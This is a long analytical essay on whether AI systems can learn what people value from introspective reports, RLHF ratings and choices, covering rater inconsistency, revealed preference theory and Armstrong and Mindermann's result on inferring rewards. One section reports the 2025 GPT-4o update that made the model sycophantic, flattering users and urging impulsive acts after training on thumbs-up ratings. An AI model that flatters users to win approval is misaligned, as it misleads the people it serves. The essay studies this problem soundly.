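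Ordinary cases avoid the worry about strange machines. People train for marathons, sit up with dying parents and spend years on books that make them miserable, and many wouldn't give these up for something more pleasant. In *Well-Being* (1986), the philosopher James Griffin cites Sigmund Freud, who was in pain at the end of his life and refused drugs other than aspirin because he wanted to think clearly. Even if Freud's reports of pain had been perfectly accurate, a system that minimised his pain would have taken away the clear thinking he cared about more.

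A hedonist can reply that Freud was wrong, or that the satisfaction of clear thought outweighed his pain. Sinhababu admits that his view is counterintuitive, but thinks that intuitions about machines and deathbeds come from the same unreliable processes as the rest of morality. By his own account, though, introspection reveals only the qualities of experience and doesn't produce beliefs about the goodness of anything outside it. Introspection can therefore support the claim that pleasure is good, but the claim that nothing *else* is good rests entirely on his sceptical argument and its premises about disagreement, error and reliability. And a system meant to learn what Freud valued, rather than what was good for him, can't set Freud's view aside just because a hedonist thinks it mistaken.

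### Why acute pain comes closest

A patient who says "that hurts" while a dentist is drilling gives about the best report of experience possible. The pain is happening now, so he doesn't have to remember it, and he doesn't have to put a number on it. It is also vivid, and even Schwitzgebel finds it hard to see how people could be badly wrong about such a pain. If the patient adds that it is worse than a minute ago, he is comparing two of his own feelings a short time apart. He only has to rank them, which requires no assumption about anyone else's scale.

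The dentist still relies on some theory. She assumes that the patient is sincere, that he means by "hurts" what she does, and that he isn't describing ordinary pressure as pain because he is frightened. But people who disagree about nearly everything else in ethics can share these assumptions. Hewitt thinks the badness of pain is in the feeling, and Korsgaard thinks it lies in the patient's resistance to the feeling. Both would take his report as a reason to stop drilling or give him more anaesthetic, so the report is neutral between their theories.

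It loses that advantage when the question is what he wants, all things considered. He might ask the dentist to carry on so that he can get it over with, or refuse a second injection because he has to give a talk in an hour. She can't learn what he wants from how much it hurts, so she has to ask him.

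## Ratings

Unlike the dentist's patient, who describes his own pain and knows what "hurts" means, raters usually judge an answer that somebody else asked for, and they have to apply a word such as "helpful". Suppose the company shows a rater two replies to the woman's story about her sister. One tells her she was right, and the other explains how her sister may have seen the quarrel. Even a rater who makes no mistakes has to decide what would count as helping her.

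### What "helpful" leaves open

Scoring instructions differ on whether a user's underlying intent counts. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) tells an AI scorer to count only how well an answer meets the user's explicit request, to ignore empathy and tone, and to give at most 2 out of 10 to an answer that avoids the request. If the woman asked "Was I right?", the reply about her sister's side might score 2. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines a helpful output partly by whether it addresses the user's "underlying intent". If she wants to make up with her sister, the same reply might win.

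Definitions of harm vary as well. The harm scale in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) runs from 0 to 3 and depends partly on whether the harm is illegal, so flattery would score close to 0. The AI scorer in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) considers, among other things, whether a response gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care", as a confident verdict on a family quarrel might.

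*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when nobody defines "helpful", one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will give consistent ratings, so checking whether people repeat their answers can't show that they understood the question differently.

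Raters agree more often after training on detailed guidelines. In *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team matched "gold" labels from a second team, which had more training on the same guidelines, 91 per cent of the time on average. This figure shows how well the first team applied the guidelines, not whether the guidelines describe a good answer.

### One comparison, step by step

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a comparison task in enough detail to show where views about value enter it. The researchers wanted to know whether people prefer a chatbot's answers when it uses what it remembers about them.

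1. They asked people to judge answers to questions those same people had put to ChatGPT. This makes the user the judge of the answer, whereas many projects employ annotators who never asked the question.
2. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to the person's memories and one without. A second model ranked 100 such pairs per person and kept the 15 in which memory made the most substantial difference. People could express preferences only about differences that this model considered substantial.
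3. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, which may not be the one that would do them more good. The instructions stressed overall preference, so each person decided how to weigh accuracy against tone or length.
4. They chose from five marks, running from "A much better" to "B much better" with "about the same" in the middle. Someone with no opinion and someone who saw large but balanced differences would both probably choose the middle mark.
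5. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other behaviour they considered abnormal.
6. Ten participants repeated 75 judgments three days later. They favoured the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" (74 per cent), but in only 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59 per cent). The researchers then built and tested their model on the "much better" judgments alone, which left 291 pairs.

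The gap in the last step could be due to chance in a sample this small. Even if it is real, leaving out mild preferences means assuming that a system doesn't need to learn them. Each of these decisions is reasonable, and the researchers disclose them. But a different question or a different rule for discarding answers would have produced different data from the same respondents, even before anyone fitted a Bradley–Terry model.

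### When one person gives two scores

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, RLHF relies on three assumptions: each person has a preference about a given response, the task captures this preference, and combining ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Researchers who study disagreement have mostly questioned the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, drawing on older studies of surveys and decisions.

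In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their earlier answers on several issues hardly predicted their later ones. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Such *constructed preferences* help explain why people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate.

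Ghafouri and colleagues add two categories and apply all four to 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies out of 100. In each case, one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least twice, and the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Category | What lies behind the scores | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
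| Constructed preference | An opinion formed while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

They selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

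To estimate how common inconsistency is, they looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They did this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a user's request was. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

Both figures are hard to interpret. The person had scored the same reply twice in only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs. In nearly all the others, the prompt was the same but the reply was different, and people can reasonably give different replies different scores. The result also depends heavily on which pairs are included, since a much wider count of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix gives PRISM a rate of 55 per cent.

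The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people but only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of these pairs should receive different scores. In one pair, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the second asks for more graphic detail. A person who scored the second prompt 20 points higher gave different scores, as the researchers thought they should, but is still counted in the 35.7 per cent. The percentages in the appendix imply that about 106 of the 240 cases are of this kind.

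The evidence is cleaner for the three pairs they considered equivalent, where 16.7 per cent of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

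Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Raters below the median on this measure gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half.

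But a rater who sees large differences between requests on the same theme will also give them widely varying scores. For example, one rater might give 10 to a question about how to prevent self-injury and 95 to a request for encouragement to do it, while another gives both 95. The first may look less consistent on this measure, although she has drawn a sensible distinction. Removing raters like her could make the labels stricter without making them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether such filtering improves a trained model, and they call this an open question.

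### Who decides that two prompts are the same?

To call two scores inconsistent, someone must first decide that they should have been similar. Ghafouri and colleagues used five principles to decide this for PluriHarms. For example, a request that targets younger children is worse, a stated safety purpose makes a request less harmful, and prompts that differ only in wording deserve the same score. One researcher applied the principles, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with the results. Most people would probably accept the principles, but they are still judgments about what matters.

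The reactor prompts show how much depends on such judgments. People gave the first an average harm score of 80 and the second 65. The technical wording may have misled them, but they may also have thought that wanting more power was a more innocent aim than ignoring alarms. The researchers themselves considered the user's purpose when they compared two questions about self-injury, one of them from a user who wanted to know the risks in order to avoid them. A rater could think that purpose matters for the reactor prompts too.

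Ghafouri and colleagues call the greeting a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100. Yet someone might give a greeting 50 because it is neither good nor bad, and 100 because nothing is wrong with it. Her opinion would be the same both times, but she would have used the scale differently. The 10 is harder to explain, though some people do find a chatbot's cheerfulness grating. The researchers are somewhat reassured that all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes. But they classified the cases partly by the kind of content, so this pattern is weak evidence that the categories are real.

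The idea of a genuine preference restores part of ground truth. In one formal model of a comparison, a rater may have a hidden preference for one option, for the other, or for neither. Her answer reveals a preference only if she has one and conditions such as wording and order don't distort it. The model therefore keeps the requirement that there be a fact to find, but allows that sometimes there isn't one. It also offers a way to find the preference, by repeating the question under different conditions. But it isn't theory-neutral, because somebody has to decide which changes in conditions shouldn't affect the answer.

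It doesn't provide authority either. They suggest that a genuine preference tends to be stable over time and across wordings, to fit with related attitudes and to predict behaviour. A settled prejudice could pass all of these tests. So could the woman's thumbs-up, which she has pressed most evenings and which predicts that she will come back. Her regret would do worse, since she has expressed it only once. A rating that passes these tests could still be a reasonable gold standard where the company needs consistency.

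### Error or a difference in values?

Two people can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree. Machine-learning researchers long treated such disagreement as noise around one correct label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticized this practice in their 2015 paper "Truth Is a Lie", and researchers who work on language now often use the term *human label variation*, which doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake.

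Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out both views as statistical models. In the first, an item *j* has one true label, μ_j, and people miss it because the item is hard, because of their own lasting tendencies or because they are tired or distracted that day. In the second, rater *i* has a personal truth about the item,

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

where δ_ij is a stable difference in how that person interprets it. People can still make mistakes under the second model, but a mistake is now a failure to express their own view.

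Chew and colleagues compared the models on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and had explained why. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If some items were hard, everyone should have had trouble with the same ones. If the annotators interpreted the items differently, certain people should have kept accepting or rejecting each other's reasoning.

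Items differed a good deal in how often the judges accepted their labels, but the judges also differed in strictness, and some pairs of people agreed more than their strictness would predict. On ambiguous items, annotators had about nine times higher odds of departing from the consensus but were less likely to reject their own earlier answers. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths fit this dataset better, but call the result "evidence toward, not a proof of" real differences in interpretation. They had only four annotators, and two people can also agree because they use the same bad shortcut.

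More data would help with some of these problems, but not with deciding what δ_ij stands for. It looks much like b_m, the systematic bias in Ghasemi and Crowley's equation, since both are stable amounts by which one person's ratings depart from a shared value. Suppose a rater always gives warm answers two points more than other people do. An engineer who thinks warmth is irrelevant will call this a bias and subtract it, while one who thinks people differ in how much they value warmth will keep it. More ratings would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but they wouldn't show which engineer is right.

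Research teams routinely make this choice, often with little comment. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare pairs of chatbot answers, then left one of them out of the human reference because that person agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). The excluded annotator may have been careless or may have had different taste. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life, which could be because law and science have clearer standards of accuracy or because tastes differ more in the arts. Readers often can't tell how many people produced a set of ratings, since only 29 of the 94 alignment papers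 that Smart and colleagues examined gave a number.

Raters also change as they work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue and interface design as influences on judgments, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state could systematically distort labels. If all raters grow impatient after an hour and start to favour short answers, averaging over more of them won't remove the effect.

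The right remedy depends on why raters disagree. If they understand "helpful" differently, the company should rewrite its instructions. If they want different things from a chatbot, the company could let the chatbot adapt to each user. Averaging their ratings is easiest to defend when they are all judging the same thing and their errors differ in direction.

### When most raters flatter

Ghasemi and Crowley ask how a system could learn the true reward when most raters reward the wrong thing. A median is less sensitive than an average to a few extreme ratings, but it also fails when most raters are biased. The 1979 Dawid–Skene method estimates each rater's reliability from patterns of agreement among the raters' answers. It did best in their simulations when 20 per cent of raters were biased. It failed when most were biased, because it rated people who agreed with the majority as more reliable.

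Their own method checks raters against axioms and multiplies each rater's weight by

e^(−η × error),

where the error is the distance between the rating and the axiom's value, and η sets how quickly trust changes. Suppose eight of ten raters flatter, everyone starts with equal weight, and η is 0.5. At each check, the flatterers are wrong by 4 points and the other two are exactly right. The flatterers' share of the total weight falls from 80 per cent to 35 after one check, 7 after two and 1 after three. The majority loses its influence without anyone having to know in advance who is honest.

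In one experiment, a simulated agent moves around a grid that contains lava and a square of "candy". Entering the lava loses the agent 50 points. The candy is worth almost nothing, but 80 per cent of the raters, the flatterers, score it at 10. The axiom covers only the lava, but the agent can use it to identify the flatterers because they also understate the harm of the lava, scoring it at −1. The agent then disregards their candy scores as well. The check would not have caught them if they had scored the lava honestly and been wrong only about the candy.

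So the method depends on axioms that people design by hand, and on the assumption that raters who are right where it can check them are also right where it can't. It also needs some truthful raters, because the system couldn't recover the true reward when all of them were biased. The experiments used simulated raters and simple environments, where these conditions are much easier to arrange than in the woman's case.

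### Thumbs-up as a target

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal in training. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

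OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. The company sided with the users, but later called this the wrong decision and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

The user trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI was checking one form of user approval mostly against others. The expert testers noticed that something was wrong because they had a view of what a good assistant is like. They could rely on their own taste and on OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

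In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might have brought the training closer to what the woman thought after two months. But satisfaction also needs interpreting, and some people stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, but the explanation fits what Sharma and colleagues found in thumbs-up data in 2026 and what Shapira and colleagues found in reward models.

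### The case for ratings

Defenders of RLHF can accept all of this and reply that statisticians know how to model noisy ratings. A model can include each rater's tendency to give high marks, the difficulty of each item and the chance that a person answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view. They answer that their four categories need different treatment, not extra parameters in one noise model, and that inconsistent raters tend to be lenient about harm. This answer is not very strong, because a single model can treat random answers differently from answers that depend on context, and it can also include a tendency towards leniency. A rater who likes warm answers is harder to handle with a richer model, because somebody has to specify whether that preference is a bias or a value.

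Constructed preferences can carry information too. If a person picks answer A in three-quarters of contexts, an engineer can reasonably record a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, provided the variation comes from legitimate considerations rather than something like the order of the answers.

People's ratings are also far from random. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated chatbot responses, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. Their overall preferences matched almost perfectly between random halves of the data. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63 per cent of disagreements were between someone who saw a tie and someone who picked a side, and when both people picked a side they usually picked the same one. Even in PluriHarms,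 89 per cent of people scored two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives within 15 points of each other, and most raters' scores varied less within a theme than chance would predict.

Agreement among raters doesn't show that their ratings measure the right thing, just as it didn't for the orthodontists who sorted the same scans. If most people enjoy flattery, two random halves of a group of raters will agree that the flattering answer is better. But many tasks don't raise this problem. When one reply answers the question and the other only repeats it, people who disagree about honesty and kindness can still accept careful raters' judgment.

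RLHF has also worked well in practice. Ghasemi and Crowley, who reject its central assumption, say it has been considerably effective at guiding language models towards safer behaviour. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows on a small scale that one group's ratings can help predict other people's preferences. A model trained on some participants' clear preferences predicted those of other participants 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for a language model without this training. The model couldn't have learned this from meaningless ratings, but it could have learned a weakness that people share, and the features it used included the number of headings in an answer.

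Practical success is therefore good evidence that ratings contain something systematic, but weaker evidence that they track what is good for users. Developers often measure success with more ratings, which have the same weaknesses as those they trained on. They can also point out that people keep spending time on the product.

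## Choices

Spending time on a product is a choice, and choices seem harder to fake than ratings. The woman gives up other ways to spend her evening when she talks to the chatbot, but she gives up nothing by pressing thumbs-up. Economists have long preferred evidence from choices, and some hoped it would let them study preferences without making any claims about people's minds.

### Preference without psychology

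Economists once explained decisions by the pleasure people expected to get from them. Since nobody could measure pleasure accurately, Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that economists should use only the order in which people rank their options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, suggesting "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference in terms of choice, so that economists wouldn't have to mention mental states.

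In *revealed preference theory*, a man who takes cake when he could have had fruit reveals that he likes cake at least as much as fruit. His choices must also be consistent, which the *weak axiom of revealed preference* defines as follows: if he takes one thing when a second is available, he never takes the second without the first from any selection that includes both.

The axiom allows an economist to build a ranking from separate choices. Suppose a café offers the man cake and fruit, and he takes cake. On another day it offers fruit and cheese, and he takes fruit. If it then offers all three and he takes one, he can't take cheese, because he has chosen fruit over it, or fruit, because he has chosen cake over it. So he takes cake, which shows that he ranks it above cheese, although the café has never offered him just those two.

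The philosopher Daniel Hausman sets out the general result in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Anyone whose choices satisfy the axiom acts as if they had ranked all the options, without gaps or cycles, and always took the highest one available. Economists can assign the options numbers, called utilities, but these show only their order and don't measure pleasure. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices they haven't observed. Inverse reinforcement learning does much the same with sequences of actions.

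If Samuelson's plan had worked, choices would have met the demand for neutrality, because an observer could have worked out someone's preferences from what they chose and what else was on offer alone.

### The last apple

Even writing that list takes some interpretation. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a polite guest may decline an apple if it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but take it if there is also an orange. Adding the orange reverses her choice between the apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom, though her behaviour is not odd.

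An economist can remove the violation by describing the options more fully, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple while leaving an orange for somebody else. But with enough freedom to redescribe the options, an economist could make any set of choices consistent, and the axiom would no longer rule anything out. Hausman imagines Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Jack's cycle disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options.

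Hausman cites a rule from the philosopher John Broome, who would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness makes it rational to care whether an apple is the last one, so the guest is consistent. But to apply the rule, economists need a view of what it is rational to care about, and Samuelson had hoped to do without one.

The company faces this problem whenever it compares the woman's evenings. On Tuesday she opens the chatbot, and on Wednesday she phones a friend instead. She may be inconsistent, or "talking to the chatbot when nobody is free" and "talking to the chatbot when a friend is free" may be different options for her. The server's log doesn't record who was free.

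### What Romeo believed

Defining preference by choice also ignores the chooser's beliefs. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She has only taken a potion that imitates death, so he could still elope with her. Hausman points out that if choice defines preference, Romeo preferred dying to eloping with Juliet. He obviously didn't. He chose death because he falsely believed he could no longer elope with her.

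A defender of revealed preference might reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking fits a person's choices, and that Romeo did prefer death in this sense. Hausman answers that economists don't use the word that way. For example, shares in private prisons shot up when Donald Trump was elected, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing such prisons. Economists explain the rise by investors' preference for higher returns and their beliefs about the election. But investors choose shares, not returns, so none of their choices directly reveals this preference.

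Defining preferences by what people *would* choose doesn't avoid the problem either. Nobody can observe a hypothetical choice, and predicting one requires assumptions about what the person would believe at the time. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear.

The meaning of the woman's return visits, like that of her ratings, depends on what she believes. If she knows the chatbot flatters her, the visits suggest that she values flattery, but if she thinks it is being fair, they don't.

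### Thoma's defence

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that such examples do not defeat the theory and establish only a "limited mentalism". On this view, economists must take account of a person's beliefs when they describe her options, but they can still treat preferences as patterns in what she does.

Beck sets out two conditions that Thoma places on these descriptions. They must agree with what the person believes about her options, as long as those beliefs are consistent. They must also include any feature that she perceives and whose presence or absence would change her choice. In one of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An economist who follows the first condition will record that Sam chose what looked like avocado cream, and won't infer that Sam likes wasabi. Similarly, Romeo believed Juliet was dead, so the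 economist would describe his choice as one between dying and living without her.

On this view, economists can keep estimating preferences from choices without any theory of what motivates people, once they have described the options properly. Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces motives. The features that would change a person's choice are the ones she cares about, so an economist who lists them is already using information about her motives.

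Thoma could reply that an observer can find these features by watching when choices change, without asking why they do. That seems right for choices that people make often and in varied conditions. But in another of Thoma's examples, someone drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. An observer who saw her only on days without such a meeting would have no reason to include meetings in the description. To decide which unobserved differences might matter, the observer would need some idea of what she is trying to achieve.

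Even if Thoma's defence succeeds, it supports only a way of describing and predicting choices. The company could use it to forecast whether the woman will open the chatbot tonight. But if her preference is only a pattern in her visits, the company can't learn from it whether those visits are a mistake by her own standards.

### A cake lover, a cake hater and a creature of habit

To find mistakes, an observer has to separate what a person wants from how well he pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose result came up briefly in connection with neural networks, examine whether behaviour alone is enough to do this. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

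- The *reward* R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants.
- The *planner* p turns a reward into behaviour. It contains all his rationality, biases and blind spots.
- The *policy* π is the resulting behaviour, which is the action he takes in every situation.

So p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and only has to work out p and R.

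Their Theorem 1 shows that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward.

Consider a man who eats cake every evening. At least three descriptions of him fit perfectly:

| Description | Reward for cake | Reward for no cake | Planner |
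|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-rational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Man who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Eats cake by rote, whatever the reward |

These are simple cases of what Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate* pairs, and three such pairs exist for any behaviour. The first pairs a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The second pairs an anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. The third pairs a planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero everywhere.

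The reversal also works for realistic descriptions. Define −p as the planner that, given any reward, acts as p would given the negative of that reward. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the minus signs cancel. Suppose the best psychological account of the man is that he loves his children, likes cake and tends to underestimate how long things take. The same actions would follow if he hated his children, disliked cake and went wrong in exactly the opposite way at every step.

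A system that didn't know which description was true might try to play safe. Say that cake is worth 1 to the man and no cake −1, or else the reverse. If the system serves cake on two evenings and he hates it, he gets −2 when he could have had 2, a loss of 4. If it serves cake on only one of the evenings, he gets 0 either way and loses 2. No plan has a worst case below 2, which is half of 4. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from Tom Everitt and colleagues. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between the best total reward the system could have obtained and what the policy obtains, and for every policy π,

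largest regret of π over all rewards ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy over all rewards.

So hedging can at best halve the worst possible loss, as long as every reward remains possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists constantly choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. The anti-rational cake hater looks like just the sort of theory that Occam's razor should remove. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue in three steps:

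1. Applying p to R takes one short instruction. Any pair that fits the behaviour therefore contains a program for the behaviour, and can't be much simpler than it.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A realistic pair has to specify things that the behaviour leaves open, such as which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. It is therefore probably more complex.

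Armstrong and Mindermann offer the third step as a conjecture and support it with examples. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to state how strong this bias is for each person and product. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

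A critic could doubt the third step, because the shortest program for a man's behaviour might itself contain his desires and plans, much as the shortest way to predict the tides refers to the moon. The realistic pair would then be as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it over them. Whether or not the conjecture holds, reversing both signs would give a pair of about the same length with the opposite values.

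Other measures of simplicity work no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity, at least if planners can read the program that computes a reward. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but not others that divide the complexity differently.

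### What could rule out the cake hater?

Nobody takes the anti-rational cake hater seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that something other than behaviour and simplicity must therefore be ruling him out. Several candidates are worth testing.

**The programming language.** A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the true planner and reward, which would make the true pair the simplest. The proof therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, roughly one in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the highest number, take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. A language with short names for human motives would favour realistic accounts, but its designer would already have built the theory of human motives into it.

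**Speech.** If the observer asks the man whether he likes cake, the answer is itself part of the policy π, which covers everything he does in every situation. A planner that gets everything backwards will also make a cake hater say that he loves cake. To use his answer, the observer has to assume that he speaks more accurately than he acts, or at least that he isn't wrong about everything. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. Shah replied that this was a better theory of human error than most, but still an assumption that could be wrong. The commenter agreed, saying they had almost certainly made mistakes about how they wanted their own life to go.

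**The brain.** Theorem 1 concerns behaviour, so evidence about how the brain produces that behaviour could add information. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, but she calls. She may want to win his money and think she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

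If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. That would settle what she wants, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Neurons have no such labels, so a researcher who finds that certain cells fire before the man eats cake needs a theory connecting brain activity to what people want in order to tell whether the cells represent desire, dread or something unrelated. Brain data might still narrow the options considerably, for example by showing that he would stop eating cake if it made him ill, or that he acts from habit and would carry on.

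**Evolution.** Some researchers treat apparent biases as efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. That could give an observer independent reasons to expect certain planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals roughly match evolutionary fitness, which they certainly don't. A taste for sugar may have helped the man's ancestors survive, but it doesn't follow that he values sugar more than his health.

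People do judge each other's wants and errors every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and connect their result with David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". One such assumption, similar to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, is that people are mostly rational. It rules out the idea that the man hates cake, but the observer still can't tell whether he simply loves cake or would rather be healthy and gives in every evening, because both descriptions make him mostly rational.

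### Learning wants and errors together

Researchers have tried to infer people's biases and rewards at the same time. Each attempt works by adding assumptions, and the assumptions differ.

Owain Evans and colleagues gave the learner a short list of possible biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or discounting the future hyperbolically, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. In the morning a man may prefer being healthy to eating cake that night, and in the evening he may prefer the cake. A learner that allows for this can infer that he values his health even though he keeps eating cake. But it has to assume that the list includes his actual biases, and that the extra weight he gives the present is a bias and not part of what he values.

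In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing it from a list. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, that work relied on one of two assumptions. The first was that people are close to Boltzmann-rational, so the learner could start from that planner and adjust it. The second was that the learner could study the planner in cases where it already knew the reward. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but for the cake eater, somebody would first have to find situations in which his wants were beyond dispute. Skalse and Abate report that learning the planner this way ran into significant practical difficulties.

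### Ambiguity that remains with the right planner

Engineers who study inverse reinforcement learning already knew that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, even when the observer knows the planner. This ambiguity is usually much milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. Some of it is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, changes nothing that matters. Some of it shrinks if the observer can watch the person in enough different environments. More observation would not reduce the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

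Skalse and Abate work out exactly what remains ambiguous for the standard planners. If a person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows it, the learner can infer from unlimited data how the person ranks every possible course of action in that environment. If the person always acts optimally, the learner can infer which courses of action are best, but can't rank the others except in the simplest environments. This is because the person never chooses a worse option, so their choices give no evidence of how the worse options compare.

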